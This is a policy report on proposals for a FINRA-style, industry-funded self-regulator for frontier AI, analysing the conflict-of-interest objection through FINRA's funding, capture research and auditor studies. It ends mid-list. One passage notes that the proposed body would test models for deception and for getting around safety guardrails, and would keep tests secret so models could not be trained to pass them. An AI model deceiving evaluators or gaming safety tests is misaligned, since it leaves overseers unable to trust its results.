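# The conflict-of-interest case against a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI

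## What FINRA is, and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers in the United States. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body like it to vet frontier AI models, the ones at or near the limit of current capability, before their developers release them. The industry would provide most of its funding. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

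The idea quickly won support from people who seldom agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, a column for Fortune, listed the endorsements and then set out an objection: critics have long accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and an AI body funded the same way might be just as lenient. This is a charge of conflict of interest, which arises when a secondary interest, such as income or a future job, tends to bias someone's judgment in a duty owed to others. The strength of the charge depends first on what FINRA does and how closely the AI plans copy it. The plans go by several names, and this report uses "AI self-regulator" for all of them.

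### How FINRA works

The SEC has governed financial markets through self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since 1934. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Thomas (2026) briefly describes how this system works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

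A brokerage that wants to trade securities in the United States has to join FINRA, and so do the individual brokers who work for it. They have nowhere else to register, whereas a company going public can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which are also self-regulatory organizations and have their own rules. FINRA therefore has more than 3,000 member firms, and its rules govern at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country.

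FINRA's budget is about $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, and comes from fees that its member firms pay. A board of governors oversees the organization. Industry governors have a material tie to the firms FINRA regulates, while public governors do not. The SEC currently requires a majority of the board to be independent of the industry.

FINRA writes rules on subjects ranging from how a firm supervises its employees and keeps its records to fraud, money laundering and customer protection, and the SEC has final authority over them. A wholesale revision of a rule goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval before it takes effect, which often takes a few months. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a follow-up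 to Thomas's first article, notes that the SEC can also rewrite a self-regulatory organization's rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does.

FINRA also acts first in enforcement, subject to government review. Its staff monitor and examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties include fines, restitution, suspension and, at the most severe, a permanent bar that puts a brokerage out of business. A firm that loses its case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

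So a private organization that isn't bound by civil service pay scales can put a company out of business with the force of federal law. This model appeals to people who think government agencies are too slow and pay too little to keep up with AI. FINRA's power also makes the source of its income matter more than it would for an ordinary trade association, whose members can ignore its advice or leave.

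As Thomas points out in his second article, Congress has used SROs not only for the securities industry but also for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and the Federal Trade Commission supervises the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. Kahn was therefore mistaken in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with an express legal mandate to delegate powers to SROs and supervise them.

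An AI self-regulator would not have to answer to the SEC, whose staff know securities law but have no particular expertise in cyberweapons or pathogens. Congress could name another supervisor and decide how much power to give it. Existing supervisors differ in their powers. The SEC can write a rule itself, while the energy commission can order its reliability organization to propose a standard on a given subject but, according to Thomas, cannot penalize an inadequate proposal.

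Congress would have to act before an AI self-regulator could have FINRA's powers. Thomas calls legislation essential to a full SRO because a statute would make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and create an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement, exempt from antitrust liability, among developers to form a forerunner of the SRO. He also suggests that the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the resulting standards. That would create some pressure to join, but companies could still stay out, whereas brokerages must join FINRA.

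### The proposals, April to July 2026

Thomas was a student at Harvard Law School when he published the first of the proposals, on 29 April 2026. He argued that a company that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers to rivals, and may also lose the investors it needs for its next model. Each developer therefore does less safety work than it might like, and an agreement to slow down together could break antitrust law. An SRO with compulsory membership would hold every developer to the same standard and make the coordination legal.

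In that first version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, as that SRO. At the time, every major frontier developer except Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum. Each member firm would have a seat on the SRO's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency would have to approve, and fees from the developers would cover its budget.

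In Thomas's example, a developer builds a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The rules then require the developer to submit the results of further safety tests before release. If the results are poor, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court itself.

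Google took up the idea on 25 June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a policy paper that links to Thomas's article and calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model. Google suggests a rough initial threshold of 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training, to be replaced when someone devises a better measure based on what a model can do. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions. It also doesn't specify who would supervise FARO, but mentions the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Energy as candidates.

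Google presents the FARO as similar to many existing organizations, including FINRA, the electric reliability body, state bar associations and the American Medical Association. These organizations are only loosely alike. For example, American doctors are licensed by state medical boards and can practise without joining the American Medical Association.

The FARO would also begin with much less power than FINRA has. Brokerages don't choose their FINRA examiners or write the rules alone, but in the FARO's first phase each AI developer would choose its own auditor and write most of the standards it was audited against. It would publish a safety framework setting out the levels of risk it recognizes and what it will do at each. Once a year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had kept to that framework. The auditor would work from predefined sets of documents, and the developer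 could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's announcement of the paper (Walker 2026), describes the audits as voluntary. Developers might have to submit the models themselves to outside audit, but only after the FARO had adopted its own technical standards.

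The third proposal was the one that caught public attention. In his personal essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to establish a "Standards Body" modelled on a federally overseen partnership or an SRO "much like" FINRA. He discusses funding only briefly, saying it would have to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

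The essay also says little about the board, which would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community (developers who publish their models for anyone to download). Hassabis promised an independent majority separately, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He pictured winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, serving with people from industry, government and open source. He also said he wanted the body at work within months, ideally before the end of the year.

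Under Hassabis's proposal, the Standards Body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had published it openly. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to assess what frontier models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. It would also test for deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would develop them in consultation with the companies whose models were being tested. Later it should be able to build its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the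 body could coordinate a slowdown by developers.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn reported this as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter, since Hassabis's wording would allow a company to hand over its model a week before launch. Hassabis writes that once the testing has proved "effective and robust", formal rules could quickly follow, and a frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. He does not say who would decide that the tests had met this standard, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear and precise roadmap to the mandatory stage.

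Hassabis copies FINRA's funding model and its place under federal supervision, but less of its daily work. FINRA mostly polices firms' conduct continually and punishes them when they break a rule, whereas his Standards Body would mainly test products before they go on sale. He also recommends strong internal security, the vetting of key staff and other good conduct, but developers would only be "encouraged" to follow these recommendations. He proposes no fines and no procedure for developers to dispute a result. Thomas, reviewing all the proposals at the end of July, called enforcement their least developed part.

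Bloomberg revealed the administration's own plan on 17 July, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described it as an attempt to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the AI companies, which had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on new models in June. Both industries would have a larger part in setting safety standards. Nobody would say how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would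 run or what exactly the SEC would do, which are the points that matter most for a conflict of interest.

In his second article, of 30 July, Thomas tried to fill such gaps and changed his own design. Developers would now elect the industry's representatives on the board instead of each holding a seat, and independent governors would outnumber those representatives. A levy on the companies that provide computing power would fund the regulator, so that no single developer would gain much leverage from its contribution. He proposed that the supervisor be an agency built out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. He thought the SEC had unmatched experience with SROs but lacked the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

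The heads of the AI companies never unanimously supported the FINRA model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, and with Altman, who was promoting a US-led international forum.

### Where the proposal stands

No AI self-regulator exists as of early December 2026. The administration came closest to creating one in the summer, when it circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order was stuck by late August.

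The companies then began to organize without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes further details that The Information reported on 24 September. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

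The plan takes FINRA as its model, but the Standards Authority would have no supervisor, so it would not be an SRO in the sense that FINRA is. No agency would approve its rules or hear appeals from its decisions, and no law would require a fourth company to join. The founders have not said what it could do to a member that broke its standards. Much of the defense of the FINRA model against the conflict-of-interest objection relies on the SEC's oversight of FINRA, and those arguments would not apply to the Standards Authority.

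Trump meanwhile settled on voluntary commitments. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and allows for later laws or regulations.

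In early October the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. His appointment encouraged people who favour an SRO. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton would probably give the six companies tacit approval to set one up. Clayton has not announced any such approval.

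The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its term is 120 days, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and would end around the middle of February 2027. It has three committees, one for reporting and response, one for critical infrastructure, and one for enforcement and accountability. Clayton said on 20 October that recommendations would come soon but declined to promise a date, according to 杨, in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The task force's early work has concentrated on using current law to make the companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Current law does not provide for an AI self-regulator that companies must join.

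On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

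## The objection, set out as an argument

### What Fortune published

Kahn's column appeared on 21 July 2026, a week after Hassabis's essay. Kahn thought the plan sounded reasonable and called it politically astute. The Trump administration had repeatedly said it didn't want to license AI models, and the proposed body would sit at arm's length from government, start out voluntary and cost taxpayers nothing. Even David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and usually an opponent of anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Industry funding, which is central to the objection, was therefore also part of the plan's appeal.

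Kahn wrote that self-regulatory bodies can suffer from "at least the appearance" of conflicts of interest, and that FINRA definitely has. He gave four examples. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of ordinary investors. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn investors away from it. In the first year it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

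Kahn inferred from these examples that an AI body might "possibly" be too lenient as well. He then quoted two analysts who were blunter. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner had told the trade publication CIO that self-regulation "is not viable", that most technology vendors lack the capacity for it and that conflicts of interest would necessarily follow. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead regardless of the harm.

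Neither remark adds much to the case. Henein was talking about vendors that regulate themselves, whereas Hassabis proposed a separate body with its own testers and federal oversight. A shortage of capacity is also a different problem from a conflict of interest. Levy complains about Hassabis's motives, but a developer could have selfish reasons for wanting strict tests, such as hindering its rivals, so motive alone doesn't show how strict the body would be.

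Yoshua Bengio also worried that developers could stay out. He wanted a roadmap to a mandatory scheme and independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards. He had made a similar point about Canada's voluntary AI code to a parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca), saying that such codes help "to get off the ground quickly" but don't guarantee what companies will do. This weakness is separate from the conflict of interest, since a voluntary body could take no industry money and still achieve nothing, but it makes the conflict worse. Unlike a brokerage, a developer in a voluntary scheme can leave and take its fees and models with it, and the body's staff would know that when they wrote up a bad result.

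Kahn concluded that FINRA "might not really be the best model" for regulating AI, either in the United States or internationally, where a government could still build a dangerous military AI system that never went on sale to Americans. But it might be the closest to a good model that anyone could get from the current administration.

### Conflict of interest and its appearance

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) separated a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary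 one. An Institute of Medicine committee later drew on his work for the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, and required only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence.

FINRA's primary interest is protecting investors, and an AI self-regulator's would be protecting the public from dangerous models. The organization's secondary interest is its income, while an examiner's might be a future job at one of the regulated firms.

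On this definition, a conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when she hears its case, even if she is honest and rules against the company. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* describes recent work in which Thompson and Archon Fung list the "honesty claim" among the common mistakes on the subject and add that officials may deceive themselves about their motives.

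The National Academies committee thought it impractical to ignore the circumstances and judge only the decisions, though that may seem fairer. It reasoned that outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision, that many professional decisions are close calls, and that the people competent to assess a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. These problems would all apply to a regulator that cleared an AI model for release based on tests it kept secret.

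Kahn's phrase "at least the appearance" raises a point of disagreement, which is whether apparent conflicts of interest are a separate category. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* treat them as one, covering cases where an official's private interests look as though they could improperly influence the work but in fact could not. The committee advised against this category. It argued that people always identify conflicts of interest from the outside, without knowing the motives, and that contrasting "perceived" with "actual" conflicts suggests that nothing is wrong until somebody gives in to the private interest. Both agree that giving in is a different offence, which the OECD calls misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

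"Appearance" is therefore too weak a word for what Kahn describes. FINRA's dependence on its members' fees is documented. If that income could sway its judgment, FINRA has a conflict of interest on either account, even if the money has never changed a decision. FINRA has only an apparent conflict, in the OECD's sense, if the income could not sway it, perhaps because no member can withhold its fees. Kahn's "at least" probably reflects doubt about FINRA's conduct, specifically whether the money has changed anything.

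The committee also graded conflicts of interest by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to a typical income or budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the decision-maker has a lot of discretion. The harm is worse when more is at stake, when the decision affects more people, and when nobody independent reviews it.

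FINRA depends on its members' fees year after year, which counts against it. The committee worried less about money that goes to an institution than about money that supplements an individual's income, which counts in FINRA's favour because brokerages pay FINRA, not its examiners. An AI self-regulator would probably have more discretion than FINRA because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, there is no settled science of testing frontier models yet. The committee thought that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. Without them, an examiner who wanted to pass a model could more easily find a respectable reason to do so.

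### Capture, leniency and lack of capacity

A conflict of interest may help bring about regulatory capture, but it is not itself capture. The economist George Stigler made the idea of capture famous in 1971 by arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Later scholars have asked for more evidence. In ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter gives the definition he worked out with David Moss, which is that capture is the consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, or the outcome of that steering. Special interests must also have shaped the policy, so a regulator that is merely wrong in the industry's favour isn't captured. Since people disagree about what the public interest is, Carpenter suggests looking at how Congress's statutes represent it. That test would not be available for a body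 like the Standards Authority, which no statute would govern.

*The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, notes that some people think of an agency as either captured or not, while others see a spectrum. Moss and Carpenter take the second view in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, holding that capture varies in both degree and kind. FINRA, for example, could be lenient with large firms and strict with small ones, or write good rules and enforce them badly.

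Proving capture is difficult. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare a typical accusation to a murder case in which the neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before. The police should certainly talk to the son, but the argument isn't enough to convict him. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one possibly interested observer expected to happen.

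They are just as critical of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, a habit they trace to Stigler. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That could be right, but inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support for the limits would have produced much the same behavior. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, another chapter of their book, Carpenter and Moss find that several generations of research have mostly turned up partial associations of this kind.

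A rule, test or penalty is lenient if it is less strict than the regulator's duty to the public requires, whatever the reason. A captured regulator need not be lenient, because the firms that control it can use it to keep competitors out. For example, an AI regulator could require safety tests so expensive that only the largest developers could afford them. The Fortune column discusses only the danger of too little regulation.

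A regulator that lacks capacity can look lenient from outside. It may have too few staff, too little money or no right to see what it is supposed to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably treat lack of capacity as a separate problem from independence, because developers currently grant outside testers access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements.

Suppose Congress pays for an AI regulator out of taxes and bars its staff from ever working for a developer, but gives it only six examiners and no right to see a model before release. It never finds a problem. Its decisions are lenient in effect, yet it has no conflict of interest, and nobody has captured it unless the developers lobbied Congress to keep it underfunded. It needs money, skilled people and access, and the developers are the obvious source of all three. The nearest real counterpart is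 CAISI, which tests models but doesn't regulate them. According to Kahn's newsletter, its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A regulator that avoids ties to the industry can lose some of the people who understand the models.

Suppose that five developers pay for the regulator, many of its examiners used to work for them, and in one year it blocks two of their models. This regulator has a conflict of interest but isn't lenient. It might still be captured if both blocked models came from the smallest developer and the other four had pushed for the tests that stopped them. Otherwise, the case against it rests on the risk that the conflict will sway its next decision and on whether the public will believe its findings. The National Academies committee took both concerns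 seriously, but it would allow a conflict where the benefits of the relationship outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards. Showing that FINRA has a conflict of interest is therefore not enough to show that nobody should copy it.

### The five premises

Kahn doesn't set out his objection as a formal argument, and he stops short of rejecting the model. An argument that did reject it would need something like these premises:

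1. FINRA's design gives the firms it regulates a hold on it.
2. That hold has made FINRA more lenient than it would otherwise be.
3. An AI self-regulator would share the design.
4. Government supervision and rules about the board would not cure the effect.
5. A feasible alternative would do better.

If all five are true, the United States should regulate frontier AI some other way.

Kahn's only support for the claim that firms have influence over FINRA is that they fund it, which isn't quite enough. A restaurant that has to pay a fixed fee for its hygiene inspection gains no influence over the inspector, because it can't refuse to pay or choose someone else. Funding gives a firm influence if the firm can withhold the money, take it elsewhere or help decide how much the regulator gets. Seats on the regulator's board and the prospect of industry jobs for its staff could also give firms influence,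 but Kahn discusses neither at FINRA.

Nearly all of his evidence concerns the second premise, and it supports only half of it. Bennett's remark and SLCG's count suggest that FINRA is lenient, but they don't show that its members' influence is the cause. A cautious or understaffed regulator could also have gone a year without using a new power, and low fines could reflect a poor judgment about what deters a large bank. The whistleblowers' charge comes closer to showing influence, because a regulator under its members' influence might well spare the biggest of them. To test the premise properly, someone would have to compare FINRA with a regulator that did similar work without industry funding.

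Kahn reports that the leading labs would fund the AI body and would "presumably" have representatives on its board. He leaves out the independent majority that Hassabis had described to Axios a week earlier. FINRA's board also has an independent majority, so the missing detail makes the AI body more like FINRA. The comparison has gained practical importance since the column appeared, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a standards body. Those talks grew out of Hassabis's essay, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

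Kahn mentions that the SEC oversees FINRA but never asks whether the oversight works, so the fourth premise goes unargued. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford that the FINRA model carries a heightened risk of capture, and adds: "You need an SEC to your FINRA." Thomas replies that every regulatory scheme risks capture and that a well-designed board and a strong supervisor can limit that risk. Nguyen and colleagues are less confident about boards. They report concern about "composition drift", in which the interests of the public's representatives shift until the board loses sight of public priorities. Whatever leniency critics have found at FINRA occurred under SEC supervision and with public governors on the board. That is some evidence that these safeguards don't solve the problem, although FINRA might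 have been worse without them.

Kahn offers no support for the fifth premise, and his conclusion counts against it. If a FINRA-style body is the closest thing to a good regulator that this administration will accept, then a better design that it would reject isn't a feasible alternative. Someone could accept the other four premises and still vote for the AI self-regulator because a somewhat lenient body is better than none. The LessWrong commentary takes roughly this position. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same high salaries, industry fees and fast procedures as an SRO, but he says it never has.

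A critic could also drop the second premise and argue from risk alone. Conflict-of-interest rules apply without proof of harm, and a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than a dishonest stockbroker. This shorter argument would hold even if FINRA turned out to have been strict. But it depends more on the comparison with other arrangements, because government officials and independent auditors have secondary interests too. The critic would have to name an arrangement with a smaller risk and show that it could test the models.

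## Who pays the regulator

A brokerage can't negotiate most of what it pays FINRA, because the same formulas apply to every member. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) describes three main regulatory fees. The Gross Income Assessment is an annual charge on the firm's revenue in the previous year, excluding commodities revenue. The Trading Activity Fee is a monthly charge on the firm's trades. The Personnel Assessment is an annual charge for each registered broker, at a rate that falls as the number of brokers rises.

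### FINRA's income and its fines

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts operating revenue for 2025 at $1,663 million, after rebates to members.

| Source of operating revenue, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | $990.9 million | 60% |
| User fees | $386.5 million | 23% |
| Contract services | $285.6 million | 17% |

User fees pay for services such as registering brokers, running qualification exams and reviewing advertisements. Contract services are work for other regulators, including surveillance and investigations for stock exchanges. An exchange could presumably take that work elsewhere, so this income comes from clients, but those clients are mostly markets rather than the brokerages FINRA examines. The totals include FINRA's subsidiaries, one of which runs a central record of orders and trades in American stocks and options. FINRA's own operating budget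 is smaller, at $1,224 million for 2026.

The regulatory fees are a small expense for the industry. FINRA's members paid about 13 cents in regulatory fees for every $100 of revenue in 2025, when their combined revenue was $776.8 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. FINRA's board, which includes industry governors, must approve any fee change. FINRA must then file the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

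FINRA aims to break even over time. It collected more than it expected in 2024 and 2025 because trading was heavy and industry revenues were high, and it returned $50 million and then $100 million to members. The second rebate came 17 months after it announced fee increases, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026). Each eligible firm recovered its $1,200 minimum annual fee, plus a share of the rest proportional to its other regulatory fees. During 2025 FINRA also cut its staff from about 4,200 to about 3,700, partly through voluntary buyouts. FINRA may have made the rebates and cuts because members pressed for them, or because it had collected too much. Either way, they show that members as a group can gain when FINRA spends less.

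FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. (The annual financial report gives $77.6 million because it adds $3.4 million in profits that wrongdoers had to surrender.) FINRA's operating budget assumes no revenue from fines. FINRA sets no target for them and ignores them when it decides staff pay. It accounts for the money separately, and the board or its finance committee must approve each use. FINRA can spend it on one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, on education and training, on investments needed to meet new legal requirements, or on rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low.

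These rules weaken the temptation to fine firms for revenue but don't remove it, because fines pay for projects that FINRA would otherwise fund with other money. In 2025 it spent $84.9 million on projects that qualified for fine money, $10.7 million more than it had imposed in fines, and covered the difference from its reserves and operating surplus. Another $10 million in fines would therefore have saved it $10 million. If this affects FINRA's judgment at all, it creates a small incentive to be strict, the opposite of the bias that critics allege.

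### A compulsory levy and a client's payment

Critics of industry funding often conflate compulsory levies with fees that a client pays to an examiner it has chosen. FINRA's regulatory fees are a compulsory levy. Every firm has to pay them, and none can choose its examiner. By contrast, a company that pays a credit rating agency to grade its bonds can hire a different agency next time. Nguyen and colleagues call the credit rating system the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy fits a developer that picks its own auditor, but it fits FINRA poorly because a brokerage that dislikes its examiner's report can't replace FINRA with a competitor.

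A firm can sometimes escape a regulator's levy by switching regulators. An American bank, for example, can change its supervisor by changing its charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) notes that JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and later back again. The paper attributes such moves to mergers and regulatory changes, but it also reports the worry that supervisors will compete to be the most lax if banks can choose among them. Congress could create the same problem in AI if it recognized two self-regulators and let developers choose between them.

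Even an unavoidable levy gives the regulator a financial stake in the industry. FINRA's income rises with its members' revenue and trading, so a rule that shrank the industry would also shrink FINRA's budget. The effect is small, though: at 13 cents per $100 of revenue, a rule that cost brokerages $1 billion in revenue would cost FINRA about $1.3 million. Expelling a firm may cost FINRA even less, since the firm's customers will probably move to another member, which would then pay FINRA higher fees.

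### Whether payment biases judgment

Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for its bond ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this four-year gap as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If the economy or the bonds had improved, both agencies' ratings should have risen. A rise at S&P alone would point to a change at S&P.

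Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by about 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues equate this to a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

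The pattern of the increases also suggests a conflict of interest. Jiang and colleagues report in the 2012 journal version of their paper that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to earn it larger fees or had lower credit quality. Issuers of weaker bonds had more to gain from a generous rating. If S&P had simply adopted a more optimistic method in 1974, its ratings of safe bonds that earned it small fees should have risen too.

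The study shows that the ratings rose, but it is less clear that they became too high. Moody's was already charging issuers, so its ratings were not a neutral standard, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. Investors also have interests of their own, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which a client's position in a company biased participants' ratings of it, although less so when the company's investors were sophisticated.

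The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends charging the issuer. It argues that this system gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. That isn't a very demanding test, because if an agency raised every rating by one category, the better securities would still have the higher ratings, but investors would underestimate the risk of all of them.

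A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence because the researchers could check the auditors' reports against independent measurements. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly emissions audits to the state's pollution regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

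Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they divided at random. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

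- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

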